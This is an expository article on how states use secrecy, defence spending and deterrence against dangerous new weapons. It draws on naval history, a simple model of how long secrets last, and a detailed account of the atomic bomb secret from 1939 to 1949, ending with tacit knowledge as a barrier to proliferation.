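# Secrecy and defence investment as responses to dangerous military technology

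## Secrecy, defence and deterrence as three responses to a new weapon

A state that learns of a dangerous new weapon, or of knowledge that could be used to build one, has three main ways to respond. Secrecy means withholding knowledge of the weapon's existence, design, production or numbers. Defence investment means spending on things that reduce the harm the weapon does if used, such as radar, gas masks, interceptor missiles or software repairs. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the potential attacker expect retaliation or failure. Governments usually combine these responses, though the three compete for the same money and can work against one another. Much of the evidence about them comes from naval guns, the atomic bomb and codes. Companies and governments now face the same choices over artificial intelligence (AI).

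Secrecy delays the spread of a new weapon to rivals. This delay is usually measured by lead time, the interval between one side having a capability and its rivals having it. But knowledge spreads slowly even when nobody hides it, so secrecy causes only part of that interval. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* (1993), a handbook on how the US government marks and restricts its secrets, therefore counts only the time beyond what the information would normally need to spread without restrictions. The delay from secrecy ends when a rival makes the same discovery, someone lets the secret slip, a spy or leaker passes it on, or the government publishes it.

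Defence should be judged by how much harm it prevents per unit of money. Deterrence should be judged by how many attacks it prevents, which is much harder to count because an attack that never came may never have been planned. In *Implications for Military Policy*, the American strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) nonetheless ranked this measure above the others once the atomic bomb existed. He argued that the chief purpose of armed forces had until then been to win wars, but must now be to avert them.

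Defence and deterrence overlap. Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) set out to join them in one theory. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* builds on the resulting distinction between deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation, and deterrence by denial, which persuades the attacker that the attack will fail. A fortress can thus limit damage during a war and also prevent wars, but it can deter only an enemy who knows about it. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) makes such knowledge a condition of the strategy, so keeping a defence secret undermines its value as a deterrent.

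### What can be secret about a weapon

A secret weapon involves at least four secrets, some of which last longer than others: its existence, its design, how to manufacture it, and how many its owner has.

The first use of a new weapon reveals that it exists, which is often the most important secret about it. Brodie's *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons* (1953) uses Hiroshima as the extreme example. The explosion showed everyone that an atomic bomb could work. It also revealed much about the bomb's destructive power and tactical use, since the United States could not hide a foreign city from foreign observers. After that, secrecy about design and manufacture could do little more than delay the first Soviet bomb and help keep it less efficient than American bombs of the same date. Secrecy about the stockpile limited what Soviet planners knew about American strength, although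 open democratic debate gave them material for good guesses.

Partial secrecy of this kind still has value, because knowing that a weapon exists is far from being able to make one. Brodie thought that a rival who already knew a weapon's general characteristics would learn little more of use without blueprints, detailed photographs, descriptions of how it was produced, accounts of how researchers overcame their difficulties, or an actual specimen, such as a shell that landed on enemy ground without exploding. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), a panel advising the Pentagon, similarly judged detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques the most worth protecting. Its members, who included the physicist Edward Teller, did not believe that anyone had ever kept a truly important discovery secret, and gave as an example the discovery that an atomic bomb could work.

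A state can hide how many of a weapon it is building even when the weapon itself is publicly known. In 1869 the French army adopted the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun. Its Belgian designer had already built several for Belgian fortresses, and staff officers from several European armies, including Prussia's, had inspected it in Brussels. Brodie surmised that the French were trying to conceal that they were building it in quantity and meant to rely on it in the expected war with Prussia.

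Numbers also differ from designs in whether a rival can discover them independently, as the physicist Louis Ridenour explained to a US Senate committee in 1946. *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, a chapter of Quist's handbook, reproduces his argument. If Ridenour thinks of a number and tells nobody, others have no way of finding it, but they can find the critical mass of uranium needed for a bomb without his help. A stockpile count or an invasion date is like the number, because a rival has to steal it or infer it from the owner's behaviour. Facts of physics, designs and production methods are open to independent rediscovery, in which someone else finds them without a leak. The rival need not even find the same design or method, since there are usually several technical ways to exploit the same fact.

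### Routine secrecy is recent

Armies have long hidden their movements, but hiding weapons became normal only in the twentieth century. Brodie's article is largely a history that shows how odd the earlier practice looks by twentieth-century standards.

The London weekly *Engineering*, founded in 1866, printed the results of ongoing armour-piercing trials, with cross-section drawings of the guns, and discussed the faults of new Royal Navy ships. In 1868 a correspondent hinted that the United States had built its Civil War ironclads in some degree of secrecy. John Ericsson, who had designed the original *Monitor*, wrote an indignant denial. He said that the sheds had been open to the public, that foreign naval officers had watched the work, and that several foreign governments had received working drawings of every part.

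The German firm Krupp went further and sold its advances. In the 1870s the German government lent Krupp its testing ground at Meppen, where Krupp invited artillery experts from all the principal nations and offered them guns and even factories in their countries. In 1895 the firm brought out a new armour plate that changed the standard of protection for warships. Within three years every navy in the world was fitting it to new ships; the US Navy bought it from two American steel companies that held Krupp licences. Those three years roughly indicate Quist's baseline, the time a first-rate military advance took to reach everyone when its inventor was trying hard to sell it. A rival without licences or drawings would presumably have needed longer.

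Governments had major naval advances they could have kept secret. Between 1855 and 1885 battleships changed from wooden sailing vessels to armoured steamships with turrets, and the heaviest naval guns grew from about five tons to well over a hundred. Brodie attributed the openness to private arms makers, who needed foreign customers, and to a liberal dislike of interfering with trade, which was strongest in Britain, the technical leader. Countries that were behind technically gained most from this openness. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy, refused for years to pay for submarine experiments that richer countries could carry out instead. Six other powers together owned some two hundred submarines while Germany had none. After Krupp built a good one for Russia, Tirpitz ordered one in 1905, and Germany's first submarine was as good as any afloat.

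A weapon that was not secret could still surprise rivals, because they could fail to act on what they saw. The needle-gun, a breech-loading rifle that a soldier could reload lying down, helped the Prussians crush the Austrians at Sadowa in 1866. The Prussians had adopted it by 1851 and used it in 1864, when they fought Denmark alongside the Austrians. The Austrians did not copy it, though they had ample opportunity.

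Brodie dated the turn from disclosure to secrecy to about 1906, when Britain built the battleship *Dreadnought*, the first ship it built in secret. The design was a smaller advance than several that Britain had published freely. Critics in Parliament and the press argued that other countries would become secretive too, and that Britain, which sought peace, would lose by it. By 1914 strict secrecy about new weapons was as universal as disclosure had been, and the German army could surprise the defenders of the Belgian forts with its howitzers.

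That date does not quite fit underwater weapons. Quist, in another volume of *Security Classification of Information* (2002), traces British secrecy markings on technical military documents back to an 1866 report on mines and torpedoes. Robert Whitehead sold the torpedo to several governments, but reportedly only three or four officials involved in its British manufacture understood the whole principle. In the 1880s the Admiralty gave different firms different components so that no outside employee would know enough to build one. Even so, foreign observers attended British experiments in the 1870s on how to sink double-bottomed ships, which only Britain then had, and the public complained about their presence. Brodie allowed for partial exceptions, and these few cases do not overturn the general pattern.

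Secrecy law developed slowly. Britain passed its first Official Secrets Act in 1889, and the United States passed its Defense Secrets Act in 1911. The US Army and Navy had no complete system for classifying documents until after they entered the First World War in 1917, and no president issued an executive order on classification until 1940. An essay on History News Network dates the modern American system, whose rules and practices still govern Top Secret, Secret and Confidential papers, to an order Harry Truman signed in September 1951.

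### Surprise devices and large developments

The value of secrecy depends on the kind of weapon, and Brodie sorted weapons into two classes. One class is surprise devices, which are usually simple. An enemy who has met one can soon copy or counter it. Examples are the corvus, a boarding bridge that the Romans dropped onto Carthaginian ships, and chlorine gas in the First World War. Industry had long used almost identical gas containers, so the only thing to hide was the decision to use the gas as a weapon. It was extremely effective the first time, but armies quickly countered it. Secrecy about surprise devices is meant to lengthen the time between first use and the enemy's countermeasure, which is any device or tactic that reduces the weapon's effect.

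Large developments, such as a better bomber or tank, come out of years of science and engineering, much of it civilian. Rivals cannot easily copy or counter them even after learning how well they perform. Brodie listed four reasons to be secret about them anyway:

- to avoid prompting the rival to build the same thing;
- to avoid making the job easier if the rival tries;
- to conceal the military thinking that led to the weapon;
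- to keep some surprise for its first appearance in battle.

Once the rival knows that the weapon exists and roughly what it can do, all of these reasons for secrecy lose force except the aim of not making the rival's job easier. With a large development, the rival's main obstacle is the work itself, and secrecy makes that work slightly harder. A surprise device loses most of its advantage once the secret is out, because the work of building it is not a comparable obstacle. Brodie used the same distinction to decide when a state should display a weapon, and acknowledged that many inventions fall between the two categories.

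The physicists who insisted after 1945 that there was "no secret" of the atomic bomb meant that the Soviet Union would eventually solve the problems for itself. Brodie replied that a great deal can happen politically before then, and that even a short-lived secret may be worth keeping. Its value depends on what its owner accomplishes while it lasts.

### Will the secret last long enough?

Suppose the owner uses the time to build a defence. Let D be the number of years the defence takes to field, and let r be the yearly rate at which secrets of this kind get out. Now cut the D years into many short slices. In a slice lasting a small fraction Δ of a year, the chance of losing the secret is about rΔ, so the chance of keeping it is 1 − rΔ. Multiplying the chances for all the slices together, and letting the slices shrink, gives

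chance that the secret outlasts the work = exp(−rD)

where exp(−rD) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −rD. The average life of a secret under this rule is 1/r years.

Suppose a navy discovers that a cheap new mine could cripple its own ships, and it needs three years to refit them. The Defense Science Board's task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, which makes the leak rate r about 0.2 per year. The navy's chance of finishing the refit before the secret gets out is then exp(−0.6), or 55 percent. If extra money halves the refit time D to eighteen months, the chance rises to 74 percent. Guarding the secret well enough to halve r, with a three-year refit, has the same effect, because the chance depends only on the product of r and D. The navy can therefore buy whichever is cheaper, a faster refit or tighter security.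 With r at 0.2, it would have to finish the refit in about six months to have a 90 percent chance of being in time.

These results are very sensitive to r. The same task force also thought it reasonable to assume that secrets become known in as little as one year. If we treat one year as the average, r equals 1 and the navy's chance falls to 5 percent.

One way to estimate r is to count the people who know. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used the same exponential form to estimate how long a faked moon landing could have stayed hidden. If each of N insiders has a yearly chance p of exposing the secret, the yearly rate is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to p times N while that product is small. From three exposed scandals, including the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, Grimes estimated p at between 4 and 245 in a million. For a project with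 5,000 insiders, that puts r between 0.02 and 0.7, and the invented navy's chance of keeping its secret between 94 and 12 percent. Using only exposed secrets probably pushes the estimates up, while Grimes's generous counts of insiders push them down. Quist's appendix *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure* instead uses known espionage cases to estimate roughly one spy per 100,000 people with security clearances, perhaps accurate to within a factor of ten. In both methods the risk grows with the number of people who know, and that relationship is safer to use than any particular value.

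Both also count only disclosures by insiders. The rate at which a rival's own laboratories rediscover the technology adds to r, and guarding the secret more closely will not lower that part.

The formula also assumes that the risk is the same every year, however long the secret has already lasted; Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, calls such a process "memoryless". But rivals look harder once something has alerted them, as Hiroshima alerted the Soviet Union, so r can rise suddenly. When r changes, one has to add up the rate over the whole period instead of multiplying a single r by D, as Grimes's *Correction* (2016) to the original paper points out. Secrets can also leak together, because a single spy can take dozens at once. A state with ten secrets, each with a 55 percent chance of being kept, should therefore not count on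 keeping five or six of them; it may well keep all ten or lose all ten. A rate from one era also can't safely be applied to another. Swire (2015), in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, argues that information technology now exposes secrets that would once have lasted 25 or 50 years. John Foster, a former Pentagon research director whom Quist quotes, doubted in 1974 that any formula could determine how long a given item should stay classified. Used with a range of values for r, exp(−rD) is still accurate enough to distinguish a plan whose secret is likely to last long enough from one that has almost no chance of working.

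The formula also needs a correction for the time a rival takes to build the weapon after learning the secret, and this often matters more than the other corrections. If building it takes B years, the secret only has to last D − B years. With B at one year, the navy's 55 percent rises to 67 percent. For a surprise device, B is close to zero and the uncorrected formula applies. For a large development project, B may be longer than D, in which case the defence is ready in time even if the secret gets out on the first day.

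## The atomic bomb secret, 1939 to 1949

B, the time a rival needs to build a weapon after learning the secret, was about four years for the atomic bomb. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Stalin then gave the Soviet project top priority, and Soviet scientists tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949. By then physicists, generals and politicians had spent ten years trying to control what others knew about the bomb.

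The atomic bomb depended on several discoveries, only some of which were kept secret. The historian Spencer Weart listed them in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) and sorted them by whether physicists had published them. By the spring of 1939, physicists had published that neutrons split uranium atoms, a process called fission, that fission releases more neutrons, and that the rare form uranium-235 is the one that splits. Over the following months, physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union separately worked out that a nuclear reactor was possible, and kept quiet about it. Three findings from the spring of 1940 also went unpublished: carbon was suitable for slowing the neutrons in a reactor, a reactor would produce a second bomb material, plutonium, and a country could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb.

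### The pact that failed in 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted secrecy before there was anything definite to hide. In 1933 he began looking for a chain reaction, in which each atom that breaks up releases particles that break up more atoms. He patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that physicists in Britain, the United States and one or two other countries show dangerous results only to one another. Senior British physicists suspected that he was after money. They also thought the reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

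News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep research on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi considered a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions.

Whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each fission released. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that he would send a cable if American physicists agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot-Curie's team reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

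The Columbia physicists found the same thing that month. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and a few days later Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to hold them. Then they heard of the French paper, and Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also expected that Joliot-Curie would eventually have to join a secrecy pact, because its members could read whatever he published while he could not read their results.

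Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris on 31 March. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted the plan would work but went along with it, as did a group in Washington doing related experiments.

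The French refused the proposal, calling it reasonable but too late because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's results. Those results concerned a different, harmless effect. Weart found further reasons in their recollections. They could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have impressed them more. They also needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb, and they expected copies of any manuscripts to reach Germany. Szilard's self-enforcing pact failed because the French cared more about publishing first than about reading other people's drafts.

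On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed the Paris team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson warned the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart thought the paper might have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union, and judged that Szilard's effort to keep such results secret had "failed disastrously". A pact to withhold them would probably have delayed these programmes without preventing them, since German chemists had discovered fission and newspapers were already writing about uranium explosions. But only Paris and Columbia were then measuring these neutrons, so they could have hidden the number for some months.

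### Censorship by post in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in the neutral United States continued. Szilard withheld a long paper on reactors and asked the US government's new uranium committee to organise other physicists to do the same. He suggested paying young physicists extra, since those who had not yet made their reputations lost the most by not publishing. The committee left the matter to the scientists, and at a meeting in late April 1940 an admiral suggested that they censor themselves.

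Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin arranged this through the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body. Journal editors sent him papers they were unsure about publishing, he mailed them to a small committee, and he told the editors which ones to print. A limited number of researchers could read the withheld papers, which Breit expected to publish eventually with their original dates. The physicist Henry Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history of the bomb project, called the arrangement very successful. It was voluntary and still nominally in force in June 1945.

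Breit's plan needed fewer people to agree than Szilard's had. He had to win over a few editors in one country. American physicists had less reason to fear that a foreign laboratory would take the credit, because European journals were silent. The fall of France also changed minds. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure.

One important paper was published despite the secrecy. In the *Physical Review* of 15 June 1940, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson described the first step by which uranium turns into plutonium, without seeing any connection to fission. Louis Turner of Princeton had seen the connection a few weeks earlier and had agreed to withhold his own paper. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, found that German scientists read McMillan and Abelson's paper, and that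 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker used it to correct his own idea for a bomb material. But the paper had no effect on German research. A German army review of February 1942 discussed the new material's prospects at length, but nobody had followed them up.

An open journal thus gave Germany the better route to a bomb, but Germany ignored it, much as the Austrians had ignored the needle-gun. German physicists also did not work out how a bomb would function. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had apparently done so in Birmingham within a few days in the spring of 1940, and any good theorist could have worked it out independently. Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme, although the Americans believed they were racing one.

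### Graphite and the German reactor

A reactor of the kind both sides were planning needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption of neutrons and found that it was tiny. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, and Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague at Columbia took Szilard's side and Fermi gave way.

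Weart thought that publishing this number might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In his account, German physicists later measured the absorption themselves, wrongly concluded that it was too high, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. If he is right, withholding the measurement helped keep Germany from building a working reactor.

In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) re-examined the measurements and concluded instead that the German graphite really was worse, because it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Physicists express absorption in millibarns, a measure of how likely a nucleus is to capture a passing neutron. In January 1941 Walther Bothe of Heidelberg measured 9.2 millibarns in graphite from Siemens, the purest that German industry made in quantity. A colleague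 had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8. Bothe's figure was about a fifth too high, and the American figures were also too high, because both sides used the same wrong value for another property of carbon. Recalculated with modern data, Bothe's readings come to about 7.7 millibarns, and the readings for the graphites that Fermi's team considered come to between 4.1 and 5.5.

The secret value that Fermi and Anderson measured for pure carbon was 3.0 millibarns, close to the modern 3.2, but Park and colleagues think errors in the experiment produced the match. A repeat in 1942 gave 4.9.

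If Fermi had published his results, German physicists would have learned that pure carbon was suitable and that impurities caused the trouble. Wilhelm Hanle of Göttingen told them much the same in April 1941, when he found the boron in the graphite. The army's review of February 1942 acknowledged the impurities but still rejected graphite because it judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. The Americans solved the problem with unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and a top wartime priority, which let them commandeer the largest manufacturer's output. Germany had received no American petroleum coke since January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel. The American choice of graphite was also a close one, since in early 1941 Szilard thought heavy water and beryllium looked more promising.

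Popp and colleagues also think that Bothe measured correctly. They date the army's choice of heavy water to May 1940, only weeks after Fermi's measurement, so publishing it could hardly have changed the decision. That date is hard to reconcile with their statement that the army relied on Bothe's result, if the result was the one from January 1941. A weaker version of Weart's claim may still hold, because a published figure could have led German physicists to look for boron a year sooner. In 1947 a Siemens manager told Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, that the firm could have supplied a little purer graphite in 1940, but the manager probably had in mind a heat treatment that does not remove boron. On this evidence, the shortage of clean raw material hindered Germany far more than the withheld measurement, which had little effect.

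### Flerov and the missing papers

Georgy Flerov was a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. After the German invasion he served in the air force and tried to follow uranium research in his spare time. The biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* describes how he noticed that foreign journals, which had regularly published papers on the subject before the war, no longer did. He concluded that the work had become secret and that other countries were building a bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to his former superior Igor Kurchatov, to the official in charge of wartime science, and to Stalin. He warned Stalin that once the West had a bomb, there would be no time to decide who was to blame for abandoning the work. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter.

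American censors would have struggled to prevent this inference. TIME publicly reported the censorship during the war, adding that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice. Censorship also caused only part of the silence. Smyth wrote that war work soon absorbed most American physicists, so hardly any papers reached the committee. To fool Flerov, someone would have had to keep publishing plausible papers under the names of physicists who had stopped writing them. Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* describes Soviet physicists drawing the same conclusion from missing names as early as 1940.

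Flerov's inference was correct, but it probably did not start the Soviet bomb project. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's interest to intelligence reports, received shortly after the June 1941 invasion, that Britain and the United States were launching massive efforts. Other Soviet scientists had seen the case for military work on atomic energy without such reports or an inference like Flerov's. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had already urged this work, citing recent research, most of it published abroad.

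### Compartments and spies

From 1942 the US Army ran the bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. The physicists' self-censorship soon gave way to what Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* calls a strict policy of compartmentalization, under which people learned only what their jobs required. Groves also used code names, background checks, wiretaps and press censorship. Roughly half a million people worked on the project, with 125,000 working on it at its peak, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books review of Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy.

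Even at the lowest of Grimes's leak rates, a group of 125,000 insiders has less than one chance in three of going three years without exposure. The project managed it, probably because the work was compartmentalised. Most of the workers did not know what they were making, so they had little to expose.

Wellerstein identifies three groups that Groves hid the project from: the enemy, America's own allies, and Congress and the public. Secrecy worked against the enemy and against Congress and the public. Groves worried a lot about Congress, which might have cut off funding for a $2 billion project that relied on untested physics. Harry Truman had looked into rumours of the project as a senator, but he learned about the bomb only twelve days after becoming president, and until then Stalin knew more about it than he did.

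Compartmentalization offers little protection against people whose work requires an overall view of the project, and two of the most important Soviet spies were physicists at the bomb laboratory in Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who had taken refuge in Britain. Ted Hall was nineteen when he approached the Soviets and told them that theirs was the only country that could be trusted with such a weapon. Both supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. They and others also passed on methods of separating uranium, plans of a plant and data on reactors. Fewer than one in a thousand project employees was a spy, but according to *Spies* (2009), by John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, the material they passed on came to about 10,000 pages.

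Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's security forces tapped phones and opened letters but did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos. American codebreakers identified Fuchs and Hall after the war from decrypted Soviet cables. Fuchs confessed, but Hall did not, and the government let him go because prosecuting him would have revealed that it could read the cables.

Two sources for the design mattered because Soviet officials feared that the Americans had planted false information. The design also weakened a separate effort by the United States and its Western allies to control the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore, because the Soviet Union could make plutonium from poorer ore more cheaply than it could separate enough uranium-235.

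### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

When Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima, he named the secret sites where work on the bomb had been done and described the scale of the industry behind it, but promised not to divulge the technical processes of production. Within days, Groves authorised the publication of Smyth's history, which outlined those processes.

Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, describes the mixed motives for publication. The scientists wanted citizens to have the facts they needed to judge atomic policy. Groves wanted a clear boundary, so that thousands of former employees would know what they could talk about. He was willing to publish the outline, including which methods of making bomb material had worked, because he thought anyone could soon piece it together from newspapers, but he kept back the details. His critics thought that a rival who knew which methods worked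 would be able to work out the details.

The historian Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), thinks that the critics were more right than Groves. Soviet managers used Smyth's book as a general guide, a checklist of problems to solve, and a primer for the thousands of engineers drafted into the project. Stalin had decided to follow the American path as closely as possible because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable. This counts against Brodie's view that a rival who knows a weapon's general characteristics learns little more without blueprints or specimens. Smyth's book contained neither, but the Soviets learned from it which of several expensive methods had worked. Its usefulness also depended on the spies, who supplied much of what Smyth had left out.

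The Russian translation shows how carefully the Soviets read the report. The first printing, of about 1,000 copies, included a sentence about an unforeseen effect that had nearly stopped the American plutonium reactors from working. The sentence was removed from the Princeton University Press edition of September 1945. The Russian translators worked mainly from that edition, but their text includes the sentence word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who reviewed the translation in 1948, concluded that a Soviet specialist had gone through the report in great detail. Wellerstein sees this as an example of how trying to hide something draws attention to it. However, a reader of his blog found that the British edition of 1945 had kept the sentence, which somewhat weakens the example.

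The Soviet edition circulated widely. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn read it in a labour camp and later lectured on it to fellow prisoners in a Moscow jail.

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress made all information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it. The government relied on this rule in 1979 when it tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

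### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

Groves told Congress that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build an atomic bomb. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) lists his forecast with others. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expected a Soviet bomb in the mid- to late 1950s, many scientists said 1952, and some people thought 1970. In 1948 many Kremlin specialists still said five to ten years. The Air Force was the only institution whose forecast was right.

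In a paragraph dated 31 October 1946 and quoted in a CIA study, intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union would probably produce a bomb between 1950 and 1953. They had very little evidence and barely changed the estimate before the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, slightly earlier than they had predicted. The test was the ninth nuclear explosion and the first outside American control. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010), Gordin called it the first proliferation.

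Groves had doubted Soviet engineers, but they did not cause delays. Other forecasters did not realise how much uranium the Soviet Union had, or how well it could use German stocks. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) traces the Soviet project back to a radium mine in Central Asia and to decades of prospecting by scientists, long before any spy reached Los Alamos.

The forecasters also did not know about the spies, which may explain most of the remaining error in the better forecasts. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) cites estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies' intelligence. Both dates fall within the analysts' range, and many scientists had forecast 1952.

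### How much time did espionage save?

Holloway's dates imply that espionage saved the Soviet Union two to three years. He bases this on what Soviet science could do unaided. The country had strong schools of physics and radiochemistry and competent engineers, and by 1941 its researchers had gone a long way towards establishing the conditions for a chain reaction. His estimate is a historian's judgement about a hypothetical, without a supporting calculation. A US Department of Energy history gives a lower figure of at least 12 to 18 months, as quoted by Stewart M in the forum discussion *What are the consequences of a longer atomic monopoly?*

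Gordin doubts that espionage saved any time. Soviet scientists could not simply trust stolen papers, so they did a lot of work to check, recheck and adapt the results. He grants that the papers "surely saved much uncertainty".

American spending suggests why stealing the bomb's design saved only a limited amount of time. By Popp and colleagues' figures, the plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium took about four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's $2 billion, while Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, took less than 4 percent. A country that receives a stolen design still has to mine the ore and build the reactors. Spending is only a rough guide to time, since a failed design can delay everything else. Even so, the stolen design probably did more to prevent a failed first test than to speed up construction.

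Gordin's estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union no time is probably too low, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. If spying saved one to three years, perfect secrecy against spies would have extended the American monopoly from four years to between five and seven.

### Sooner or later

Those extra years bear on the post-war argument about whether there was a secret at all. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes nine young physicists who wrote a book to show that scientific secrecy was futile. According to the CERN Courier, Szilard and his Chicago colleague James Franck told policy makers that nobody could keep the underlying ideas secret and that many countries could make bombs if they got the material. They were right about the ideas, as Maslov and Flerov had already shown.

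Brodie thought what mattered was whether the Soviet Union got the bomb sooner or later. In 1953 he thought that nobody would probably ever know how much the leaks had hastened it. But he called it dogmatic to insist both that leaks were inevitable in so large an operation and that they had not helped the Russians much.

The Korean War is the best case for thinking that delaying the Soviet bomb would have mattered. Stalin turned down a North Korean request to support an invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention. In 1950 he agreed, partly, Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev think, because he expected the Soviet bomb to deter the Americans. If the bomb had come in 1951 or 1952, he would have had to decide without it. But by 1950 the communists had also won in China, and American troops had left South Korea. A later Soviet bomb might have delayed or even prevented the war,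 though nobody can show that it would have.

A longer monopoly might also have done harm. Hall, whose spying became public in 1995, suggested that without a Soviet bomb the United States might have dropped an atomic bomb on China in 1949 or the early 1950s. He had an obvious interest in believing this, and he himself called such talk "purely hypothetical". Both his argument and Brodie's imply that it mattered when the monopoly ended.

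During the American nuclear monopoly, officials could only guess how soon other countries would get the bomb. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes this question as a crucial driver of policy. If Groves was right, officials had until the mid-1960s to negotiate international control or prepare for a hostile nuclear power, but the intelligence estimate of October 1946 implied they had only three to seven years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than three years after that estimate.

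## Know-how, materials and equipment as barriers once the idea is known

The Soviet Union had the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945 and still needed four years to test a copy. A state with a design must still produce the bomb material, obtain specialised equipment, and find or train people who can do the work. These tasks account for most of B, the rival's building time, and they remain even when secrecy about the idea has failed, because a spy can steal very little of what they require. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists some of what a would-be nuclear state needs besides the will: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, processing plants, money, and institutions that can manage a large construction project.

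### Skills that documents leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and that documents do not convey. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that this skill is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of the opposite, explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and then store and copy without meeting. A drawing of a part is explicit knowledge, while an experienced engineer's sense of whether a slightly flawed part will still work is tacit.

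Part of their evidence is that the first bomb designers badly misjudged the job. In a summary for The Independent, the two sociologists wrote that the Manhattan Project's physicists at first expected only the production of plutonium or enriched uranium to be difficult. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

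The bomb's later spread also fits the argument that documents don't contain all the knowledge needed to build one. The American project had taken about three years. Britain took almost six, from its decision in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952, even though it knew that a bomb was possible, could read the Smyth Report and had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. But Britain also had far less money and no war to hurry it, which weakens the comparison.

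MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if countries stopped designing nuclear weapons and the designers retired without training successors, the weapons would in an important sense become "uninvented". A government that wanted them again would have the old documents but would have to rediscover much of the skill. Unlike published facts, know-how can therefore become harder to acquire over time.

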